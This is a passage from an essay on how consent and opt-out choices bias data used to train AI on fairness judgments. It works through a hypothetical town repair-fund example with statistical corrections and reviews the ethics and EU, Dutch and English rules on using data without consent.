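The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, had earlier worked out a formula that explains why so many responses were of so little use. Write $f$ for the share of the target population whose data are included, $\rho$ for the correlation between sharing and the answer, and $\sigma$ for the spread (standard deviation) of answers in the whole population. Then

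$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

This is the basic error formula, $m(S-N)$, in another form. The sharers' average differs from the true average by the covariance between sharing and the answer, divided by $f$. That covariance is $\rho$ times the standard deviation of the answers times the standard deviation of sharing, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing by $f$ gives the formula above.

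In Case B, 73.5% of residents share, so the middle term is $\sqrt{0.265/0.735} = 0.600$. When 45% of people want something, the spread is $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55} = 0.497$. The correlation between sharing and wanting need first is 0.338. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.338 \times 0.600 \times 0.497 = 0.101,$$

which is the 10.1-point gap between 55.1% and 45%.

The Facebook survey reached roughly one American adult in a thousand each week. This makes the middle term about 32, more than 50 times as large as in Case B. A correlation of about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering, too weak to notice in ordinary life, is then enough to cause a 17-point error.

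England's health opt-out leaves 94.4% of patients in the data, which makes the middle term 0.24. A correlation of 0.01 would then shift the estimate of an evenly split opinion by about a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison is rough, because the correlation can change with the number of people who share, but it helps explain why a volunteer sample of a large population is much riskier than a dataset that includes nearly everyone.

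The error from the formula can also be converted into an equivalent sample size. A random sample of $n$ people has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a dataset with a known error is about as accurate as a random sample of $(\sigma/\text{error})^2$ people. For Case B this is (0.497/0.101)², or about 24. The town's data on 7,350 residents is therefore about as accurate as a survey of 24 residents chosen at random, provided that all 24 answered. Bradley and colleagues put the equivalent figure for the Facebook survey in April 2021 at fewer than ten.

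All of these calculations need the true answer, which designers rarely have. When they do have it, they can use it directly. Since June 2021, another American survey panel, AP–NORC, has weighted its Covid surveys so that their vaccination rate matches the official one. But no agency counts how many people would leave more to a daughter who nursed her mother. A company could instead measure the bias in a related behaviour that someone does count, such as the charitable gifts people declare for tax. Bradley and colleagues think it is promising to use the bias in one answer to correct another, but this would work here only if selection affected views on fairness in much the same way as it affected donations.

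### Assuming nothing

Designers who don't know the true answer can still work out its lowest and highest possible values. Calculating these limits, called bounds, requires no assumption about why people refuse. In Case B, 4,050 sharers want need to come first and 2,650 residents are missing. Support is 40.5% if none of the missing residents agree with those sharers and 67% if all of them do.

The range contains the true figure, 45%, as it must, but it also contains 50%, so the town can't tell which policy most residents want. If the town instead split the fund in proportion to support, the neediest should get between $405,000 and $670,000, and the data alone can't narrow that range.

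The width of the range equals the share of people who are missing, so bounds are much more useful under opt-out than under opt-in. If 5.6% of people were missing, as in England, any majority above 53% among sharers would be a majority of everyone, whatever the missing people preferred. With 73% missing, as when 27% of German Facebook users completed a data donation, even a unanimous sample wouldn't establish what the majority wanted.

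Designers can narrow the range by adding an assumption they have some reason to believe. Given the evidence that people who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys, they might assume that non-sharers are no keener on helping the neediest than sharers of the same age. The upper limit in Case B would then fall from 67% to 54.2%, but the range would still include 50%.

### How much selection would reverse the decision

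Bounds cover every possibility, including unlikely ones, such as all 2,650 missing residents having the same opinion. In a sensitivity analysis, designers instead calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the decision, then judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

Need first loses its majority in Case B if fewer than 950 of the 2,650 non-sharers (35.8%) support it, which is about 19 points below its support among sharers. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) proposes a similar check for surveys of behaviour, in which researchers calculate how many missing people it would take to reverse a statistical result, under a range of assumptions about how much those people differ from respondents. In Case B, it would take just over 1,700 opponents among the non-sharers.

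Another way to measure selection is to divide supporters' sharing rate by opponents'. The table shows what true support in the town would be for several values of this ratio, given the same data from sharers.

| Supporters' chance of sharing, relative to opponents' | True support for need first | What most residents want |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (every opponent shares) | 67.0% | Need first |
| 1 | 55.1% | Need first |
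| 1.23 | 50.0% | Tie |
| 1.35 | 47.6% | Order of arrival |
| 1.5 (Case B) | 45.0% | Order of arrival |
| 1.80 (every supporter shares) | 40.5% | Order of arrival |

The first and last rows are the bounds. The ratio of 1.35 comes from volunteers in the American time-use survey, so selection as strong as researchers have already measured for a related behaviour would be enough to reverse the town's decision. A careful designer would not treat 55% support among sharers as a mandate. If 70% of sharers had wanted need first, the ratio would have to exceed 2.33 to overturn the majority, and the designer could be much more confident.

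The weakness of sensitivity analysis is that someone has to decide which values are plausible. A company that wanted to use its data could pick a narrow range and a critic could pick a wide one, and nobody could tell from the data which range was right.

### Changing the request at random

A company can learn something about people who are reluctant to share their data by persuading some of them to share it. Suppose it asks half the people in a town, chosen at random, to share their data for nothing, and offers the other half a small payment. Of the people offered nothing, 60% share, and 58% of those sharers want need to come first. Of the people offered payment, 75% share, and 55% of those sharers want the same.

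Because the company chose the halves at random, they contain the same mix of people. People who share and want need first make up 0.60 × 58 = 34.8% of the first half and 0.75 × 55 = 41.25% of the second. The payment therefore added 15% of the population, of whom 6.45 points want need first, so support among the people it added is

$$\frac{41.25 - 34.8}{75 - 60} = 43\%.$$

People who shared their data only when paid are 15 points less likely to support putting need first than those who shared without payment. This is direct evidence of selection, and the company obtained it without any information about the quarter of the population who refused both requests. If those who refused resemble the people who shared only when paid, overall support is 52%. If fewer than 35% of them support putting need first, overall support is below half.

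The calculation assumes that everyone who would share without payment would also share for money. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) makes the same assumption about surveys, citing experts who argue that payment makes up for a lack of other reasons to take part. But an offer of money may deter some people, much as the list of lower prices did in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's Facebook experiment.

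A few such people can change the result a lot. Suppose 5% of the population would share for nothing but not for money, so the payment added 20% and drove away 5%. The company would calculate that 43% of the people added wanted need to come first. The true figure would be 52% if 80% of those driven away wanted this, and 37% if only 20% did.

The payment must also not change people's answers, and the samples must be large. With 5,000 people in each half, the 95% margin of error on the 43% estimate is about 11 points, because the estimate depends on a small difference between two large groups.

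Wing (2019), in *What Can Instrumental Variables Tell Us About Nonresponse In Household Surveys*, applied this approach to a 2011 Swiss election survey that offered incentives at random. The incentives raised the response rate substantially. People who answered only because of them held more nationalist opinions than people who would have answered anyway, and weighting by background traits did not account for the gap. This is stronger evidence of selection on opinions than the vaccine surveys provide, because the random incentives reveal the views of people who would otherwise have been missing. But it concerns nationalism, not how people would divide a scarce resource.

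*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) also used random incentives, in a survey asking academics what kinds of research grant they preferred. The researchers randomly assigned payments and reminders, which significantly affected who completed the survey. They then used a correction devised by the economist James Heckman to estimate the views of everyone, including people who ignored every request. The correction assumes a particular mathematical relationship between the unmeasured reasons for answering and the answers, and it is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

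Small changes to a request may not affect enough people's decisions to help correct for selection bias. An American voting survey randomly varied whether people got a postcard in advance, how long the study's title was, whether the prepaid cash was visible and whether political questions came early. According to *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025), these features were too weakly related to response to be useful. The researchers instead used records of repeated attempts to contact people, and report that these corrected the overestimate of turnout.

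Reminders are cheaper than payments, and most companies and survey teams already send them. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, show how to use the full history of who received each request and when they answered. They used it to estimate an 18-point gap between male and female students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in plans for a career as an entrepreneur. They also prove that randomly varying the total number of requests isn't enough if people's willingness to answer changes over time, as it might when a third reminder arrives during exams. If willingness stays the same, researchers don't need to randomise at all.

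### Asking the people who refused

Asking non-sharers is the most direct way to learn what they want. Someone who won't let a company train an AI on years of private chats may still answer one question about a repair fund. The company, or preferably an independent survey team, could invite a random sample of non-sharers to a short survey with its own consent form, pay them for their time and promise not to train on their answers.

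In Case B, suppose the team interviews 300 of the 2,650 non-sharers, chosen at random, and all of them answer. About 17% will say they want need first, with a margin of error of roughly four points. Combining the two groups gives

$$0.735 \times 55.1 + 0.265 \times 17.0 = 45.0\%.$$

The margin of error on this total is about one point, because the uncertain part covers just over a quarter of the town. The 300 interviews correct the refusal bias that weighting the 7,350 records could not remove.

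Some people will refuse the survey too. If only half the sample answers and 17% of them want to put need first, the share for the whole town could be anywhere from about 43% to 56%, which is too wide a range to show which view has the majority. If 80% answer with the same split, the range is about 44% to 49%, so most of the town prefers order of arrival whatever the others think, apart from chance variation in the sample. A high response rate in a small follow-up is therefore more useful than a moderate one in a large follow-up. Getting a high rate takes effort, and a Dutch hospital that phoned patients about consent got a decision from only about half of them.

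Follow-up surveys may also attract the less determined refusers. But each person who answers shrinks the missing group, and designers can apply bounds or sensitivity analysis to the rest. A follow-up of people who switched off a chatbot's training setting would still miss people who never used the chatbot. The team would have to find them through a general population sample.

### A limit on prediction errors

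The methods so far estimate what people want on average, but designers may also want to know how often a model trained on sharers will be wrong about everyone else. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) shows how to estimate the worst case before anyone uses the model. The method needs detailed population data on only a few of the traits that affect who is in the dataset, such as income and education. For the other traits, it needs only the population's averages and variances, which are often public.

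The method has three parts:

1. It weights the records by the traits with full population data, as in ordinary reweighting.
2. It searches the dataset for other traits that seem to affect selection, by finding which ones must play a part if the weighted records are to match the population's averages.
3. It assumes the least favourable value of those traits for each kind of record, and recalculates the model's error.

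Suppose disability is the only trait that matters, and 10% of the people in the data are disabled, compared with 25% of the population. The model is wrong about 40% of disabled people and 10% of others. Its measured error rate is 13%, but its true rate in the population is 17.5%. If the designers know the population's disability rate but lack full population records, the third step gives an upper limit of 40%, the error rate if everyone were disabled. This limit is valid but well above the true rate.

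The calculated limit was tighter in tests by Liu and colleagues. They took 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health research programme, as their population, removed people according to traits such as income and insurance, and trained models to predict illnesses from the remaining records. The limit held in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for ordinary weighting, the next best method. The typical excess was small, at 0.06 on a scale that penalises confident wrong predictions.

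The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other methods try to estimate the error itself. An unbiased estimate should fall below the true value about half the time, while the new method is designed to overestimate and so should exceed it more often. But a designer who wants to avoid an unexpectedly large error needs a figure that is seldom too low.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real selection, using emergency department records from one US hospital to predict illness among All of Us participants. The limit was close to the true error for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the conditions where they could check. They treat All of Us as nationally representative, but its participants chose to enrol, so the benchmark may itself have a consent bias. The researchers warn that the limit can be too low when selection is very strong or samples are small. They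 tested mainly simple models with few variables and leave large language models to future work.

The method does not solve Case B. It assumes that once designers account for the traits behind selection, the outcome has no further connection with who is in the data, and its search excludes the outcome from those traits. In Case B the outcome is the preference, which directly affects who shares. With age as the only recorded trait, the calculation reduces to weighting by age. A model that predicts that every old resident wants need first would be wrong about 31% of old sharers, and the method would report 31% as its worst-case error rate for the old. The true error rate among all old residents is 40%.

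### Having an AI guess

Companies could also use a language model to predict what the missing people would say. A model trained on a large part of the internet can draw on information about groups that are scarce in the company's own data, which ordinary weighting can't do.

In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested this with data from a 2017 German election study. They trained language models on only some of the participants, then had them predict how a random fifth of all participants had voted. One training set contained only students, another only residents of the eastern state of Thuringia, and a third only unemployed people. The models received traits such as age, income, religion and views on immigration.

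For the students and the Thuringians, small language models trained on the biased sample generally came closer to the true result than standard statistical methods did, and they were also more accurate than language models that had not been trained on the survey. Their estimates still differed from the true vote shares. For the unemployed, who made up only 2% of participants, the advantage disappeared, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, did best without training on the survey.

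This is good evidence that language models can help when a sample covers too few kinds of people. It is much weaker evidence about refusal, because everyone in the test had agreed to an interview and said how they voted. Holtdirk and colleagues note that they created the biased samples by leaving out most of the study's participants, which only imitates a survey that people volunteer for.

A model trained on Case B would learn that 39% of young sharers and 69% of old sharers want need first. Given only the ages of the 2,650 missing residents, it would predict that 52% of them want need first, when the real figure is 17%. Combining these predictions with the sharers' answers gives 54.2%, the same estimate as weighting by age. AI models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in the German test and could infer more from a richer set of traits, but they can't distinguish two people whose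 recorded traits are the same.

General knowledge from the internet may not fill the gap, since people who avoid sharing data probably also write less in public. It could also add another bias. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which simulated survey answers were least accurate on sensitive topics, where they shifted towards socially desirable answers. Helping the neediest sounds kinder than helping whoever applied first, so a model might exaggerate support for it among people who declined to share their data.

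A language model would be more useful alongside a follow-up survey. The town could have it predict the answers of all 2,650 non-sharers, interview a random 300 of them, and adjust the predictions by the average error. If the model predicted 52% and the interviews found 17%, the town would lower the model's estimate by 35 points. The interviews would remove the bias, and good predictions would reduce the number of interviews needed.

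## Should consent give way when it biases the data?

Interviews with people who refuse to share their data can correct an average only if those people agree to talk. A hospital or company could avoid the problem by using everyone's data without asking. This is hard to justify as a general rule, because consent bias is often small and overriding a refusal has its own drawbacks. Replacing opt-in with opt-out is easier to justify when opt-in mainly excludes people who never answer. Dutch research rules and a new European health data law both come close to that position.

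### The case for not asking

One person's refusal can affect others. In Case B, most residents want the repair fund to take applications in order of arrival, but they don't get their way because many of them kept their data out. This includes residents who did share their data.

Sometimes the bias harms the people missing from the data, as it would have if officials in North Carolina had handed out masks according to phone data.

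In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) base their argument on a "duty of easy rescue", which requires people to help when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others is large. In the philosopher Peter Singer's example, a passer-by should save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it means getting muddy clothes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues extend the duty to groups. If everyone could end a blood shortage by giving a few millilitres, everyone should, and they think the same applies to medical records.

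Using medical records without consent may pose very little risk to each patient. By one rough estimate, an American has a 0.02% chance each year that a breach at a healthcare provider will expose her record, compared with a 0.7% chance of injury on the road. Refusing consent gives her little protection, since the hospital keeps the record anyway and thieves can steal it from there. Requiring consent can seriously harm research. When the Hamburg Cancer Registry introduced a consent requirement, registrations fell by 70% and research using the registry stopped.

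Porsdam Mann and colleagues would therefore let researchers use records without consent when the risk is minimal. They would require consent for riskier studies unless getting it is impractical and the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm. Some members of the public find this kind of argument persuasive. After Hill and colleagues explained selection bias to their discussion groups, one man suggested that researchers should "avoid the issue of going for consent".

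The argument for overriding consent depends on a large benefit to others. A study of a common drug's side effects may offer one, but a company that wants to train a general chatbot on family quarrels has a weaker claim. Dropping the consent requirement also wouldn't add people who never had data to share, such as those who don't use chatbots.

### Is the bias large enough?

Rothstein and Shoben (2013), in *Does Consent Bias Research?*, reply that the amount of consent bias is overstated, that common statistical methods can usually account for it, and that any remaining bias is reasonable to accept for the sake of ethical research. Each of these points is true in some circumstances.

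The bias is small in some datasets and large in others. In the Ontario survey, restricting the data to people who allowed record linkage changed the flu vaccination rate by about one point. Rothstein and Shoben note that when Texas let parents opt out of the storage of newborns' blood samples for research, 6,900 out of 240,000 did so in five months. With 2.9% of samples missing, no percentage calculated from the rest could be wrong by more than 2.9 points. But in the German general practice, consenters' records overstated the rate of chronic illness by 22 points.

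Statistical correction has a similarly mixed record. Weighting removed most of the bias in UK Biobank, but recorded traits explained only about a third of the volunteering gap in the American time-use survey. The word "usually" therefore seems too strong for behaviour and opinions, which matter most to an AI that learns about fairness.

In *How and when does consent bias research?* (2013), Groenwold and colleagues challenged Rothstein and Shoben's calculations. As Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe the exchange, Rothstein and Shoben had worked through only a few scenarios for a hypothetical study, and many other scenarios produced extremely large errors.

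The consent rates in Rothstein and Shoben's notes show how consent can bias the data. The rates are 90% for blood donors, 70% for non-donors, 90% for people who exercise and 60% for those who don't. Suppose a quarter of the population gives blood, half exercises, and the two are unrelated, so the true odds ratio is 1. The four rates don't determine how many people who do both will consent. If 80% of them do, the odds ratio among consenters is 0.40, and if all of them do, it is 0.77. Blood donors would wrongly appear less likely to exercise in both cases, but the error is much larger in the first.

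Rothstein and Shoben's third point is that the remaining error is acceptable. Whether it is depends on how close the decision is and on whether the error falls mainly on a small group.

### Does bias defeat the claim to consent?

Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, argues that consent bias, however large, can't create a duty to take part in research. It may be a reason to prefer compulsory participation if people already have that duty. Ploug also denies that the duty of easy rescue, which is to help others when doing so is easy, requires people to take part, because research often prevents no harm and people can help in more direct ways, such as giving blood or money.

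Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that societies already impose burdens such as taxes and jury service. Ploug answers that a health record, unlike tax money, reveals something about the person it comes from and contributes directly to a particular purpose. The difference is even greater when an AI learns people's views on fairness, because using someone's private choices to set a public rule is a little like casting a vote on her behalf.

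Ploug thinks that even if people had a duty to take part, supporters of compulsory participation would have to show that the bias is common and serious, or especially likely in the project at hand. They would also have to show that it is likely to affect medical practice and cause significant harm. A list of differences between consenters and refusers isn't enough, because a difference in age, for example, need not distort a result.

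The first requirement is reasonable, and the evidence meets it for some projects but not for consent in general. The second is easier to meet for an allocation system than for medical research, because a biased allocation rule affects people as soon as an authority uses it, while a biased study may never influence a doctor. So far, the examples of consent bias affecting people through such a rule are hypothetical.

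Ploug also argues that compulsory participation could damage the data. In studies Ploug cites, 12% to 15% of patients said privacy concerns had led them to withhold information from health workers. Abolishing England's national opt-out would recover the records of about 5.6% of patients. But if it led another 5% to start withholding information from their doctors, much of the gain could disappear, and analysts wouldn't know which records were incomplete. Those patients might also get worse care.

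It's uncertain how many people would react this way. In an American study that Ploug cites, 75% of people agreed that being asked for consent to each use of their biological samples would increase their trust. However, Hutchings, Loomes and colleagues (2021) found in *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing* that many people thought it was enough to be told about research, or that researchers needed no consent at all. In one Australian survey of 919 hospital patients, 54% preferred opt-out and 28% opt-in. All these figures come from people willing to answer questions, so they may understate objections to sharing.

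### What the rules allow

Some research rules let ethics committees waive consent when it would be impractical to obtain. Researchers often cite bias as a reason, but the systematic review *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* points out that a biased study can still be practical. Researchers may be able to ask every patient for consent and still end up with an unrepresentative sample.

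The Dutch code of conduct for health research avoids this confusion by treating bias as a separate ground for going without consent. De Man and colleagues explain that researchers should normally ask for consent, but can do without it if asking would produce a low or selective response that they can't correct for. They can also do without it if asking would burden the patient too much, or if the care provider can't reasonably be expected to ask. The research must serve the public interest, patients must not have objected, and researchers must protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.

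In effect, the exemption replaces opt-in with opt-out. At the Dutch hospital that introduced opt-in consent, about 8% of patients refused and 27% didn't answer. If the missing patients differed from the rest by 20 points, opt-in would produce an error of about 6.9 points. If only the refusers were missing, the same gap would produce an error of 1.6 points. The exemption removes the bias from patients who don't answer, but not the bias from those who refuse. It also requires researchers to judge in advance that they can't correct for who responds, which is difficult without data on the people who would be missing.

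#### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates a European Health Data Space, through which researchers, companies and public bodies can apply to use health records. Its rules on this "secondary use" apply from 26 March 2029, or from 2031 for some categories of data. They don't require consent, but anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later opt back in.

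Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, confirm that secondary use includes training AI. Their guideline, which isn't binding, also makes clear that the opt-out has several limits:

- It doesn't cover anonymised data.
- It applies only in the country where a person makes it, so someone treated in two countries may have to opt out twice.
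- It doesn't affect separate national schemes, such as cancer registries, unless national law links them.
- It doesn't affect projects approved earlier. Since a permit can last ten years and authorities can extend it once for up to ten more, a project could keep using someone's data long after she opts out.

A country can also pass a law that makes refusers' data available in certain cases. The applicant must be a public health body or someone carrying out public work, and must need the data for purposes such as public health, official statistics or important research in the public interest. It must also have no other way to get the data in time and under equivalent conditions. The regulation doesn't list bias as a reason, although a public body might argue that data without refusers aren't an equivalent source. A company training a commercial product on its own behalf couldn't use this exception.

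The regulation also addresses bias by requiring publicly funded datasets to carry a quality label that covers, where applicable, how well they represent the population. The label could warn a designer that older patients are missing, but it wouldn't reveal that people who refused have different views. The law also bars anyone from using the data to make decisions about job offers or to give people worse terms on insurance or loans, according to the European Parliament's summary, *European Health Data Space*.

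#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the data used to train high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people the system will be used on. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this requirement but delayed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems such as those that assess eligibility for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

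The 2026 regulation also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Now organisations that use those systems can too, as can providers and users of other AI. They can use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

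These rules help against selection on known traits. For example, a city could check whether disabled people are underrepresented in its data. The rules help much less in Case B, where even full information about sharers' ethnicity and health would not show what refusers consider fair. The permission also applies alongside data protection law, so it doesn't entitle a company to train on the records of people who refused.

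#### England's public deliberation

In England, the government asked members of the public what choices patients should have. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) reports the results of discussions held in four cities. Of the 123 people recruited, 106 completed all 18 hours. Researchers also spoke to 72 people from groups whose views earlier research had often missed, and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,006 people.

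The participants recommended keeping an opt-out system but changing what it covers. In the main discussions, 77% supported removing the right to opt out of data use for planning and improving NHS services, provided there were safeguards against misuse. They wanted people to keep the right to opt out of research. They also asked for a single, simpler way to opt out, with more detailed options for those who want them and occasional reminders of what each person has chosen. The recommendations are not government policy.

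About a quarter of participants in the main discussions saw a strong case for allowing no opt-out. They thought people who use a free health service should accept a duty to let it use their data. Many people in the 72-person group disagreed. Transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse were especially worried about misuse, and insisted on having a choice even if the data were secure and had no names attached.

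Removing the need for consent may not protect the people missing from the data, because some of the groups most at risk of being overlooked also have the most reason to fear being recorded. A majority vote among people comfortable enough to spend 18 hours discussing NHS data shouldn't decide the question for them.

### May an AI guess what a refuser wants?

A company could respect a refusal and still try to work out what the person would have said. In Case B, 69% of old sharers want the fund to help the neediest first, but only 27% of old refusers do. An AI that assumed each old refuser agreed with most old sharers would be wrong about 800 of the 1,100 old refusers.

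More accurate guesses would create a different problem, because an AI that could reliably infer someone's views from her neighbours, purchases and age would have the information she chose to withhold.

Estimates for whole groups are easier to defend than guesses about individuals. Reweighting, for example, doesn't attribute an opinion to any particular person who refused. Designers should still publish how far the estimate could be wrong if refusers differ from people who consented. Letting an AI act on a guess about one person needs a much stronger justification, and that person should at least be able to see and correct the guess.

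Using refusal to make predictions can be unfair even when it makes them more accurate. In the German practice's records, patients who consented were more often ill. An AI trained on those records might therefore give lower priority to patients who refuse consent, including those who are seriously ill. People could then feel pressured to share their data to get care.

### Being counted without being recorded

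Someone who refuses to let a company keep or learn from her data hasn't necessarily given up her claim to equal consideration when the system divides a resource. Elections with secret ballots already separate the two, since officials count each person's vote without keeping a record of how she voted.

Refusing to share data is different from not voting. Someone who switches off a chatbot's training setting has only answered a question about her chats, while a non-voter has turned down an invitation to be counted. Non-voters also keep their right to use public services such as the local hospital. The objection that people who refuse to share data should expect no more influence than non-voters have overlooks both points.

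**Aggregate statistics** can include refusers in estimates of need. A hospital could report how many patients in each age group and district have a disease without giving researchers any individual records. In the town, these totals would let an AI divide the repair fund between young and old according to actual need. The English recommendations come close to this because everyone's data would help plan services, but people could still keep theirs out of research.

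The European opt-out is stricter. It also removes people who opt out, if they can be identified, from the data that authorities use to answer later requests for anonymised statistics. Someone who objects to a company studying her record may therefore be missing from a count of people with her illness, unless national law makes an exception or another source, such as a cancer registry, includes her. A separate choice about aggregate statistics would let her refuse one use and accept the other. However, totals for very small groups can still identify people, and they don't measure what people consider fair.

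**A separate anonymous vote** can let refusers help choose the rule. The town could send every resident a ballot asking whether to put need first or follow the order of arrival, and keep the votes separate from all other records. Unlike a survey of refusers, which estimates their views, a vote gives every resident a direct say.

Turnout could still be uneven. Suppose 70% of sharers in Case B vote but only 35% of non-sharers do, and voters in each group are typical of that group. Need first would get 49.3% of the vote and lose, which is the outcome most residents want. The result would go against the majority only if non-sharers' turnout were less than about 43% of sharers' turnout. A real allocation rule may involve many more choices than one ballot can cover, but voters could still decide its main priorities.

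An appeal can correct a decision about one person. Suppose the AI rejects a woman's application for an urgent repair because it has no record of her leaking roof. She could show an official the damage, and the town could use that evidence only for her case and then delete it. The European health data law gives people a right to complain about breaches of its data rules, which is different from a right to challenge how an authority divides a resource.

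Appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. At the Dutch hospital, 40% of patients aged 80 or over never answered the consent question, and many of them might not answer a rejection letter either. The town could compensate by sending inspectors, with the residents' permission, to a random sample of homes for which the AI has little information, instead of waiting for complaints.
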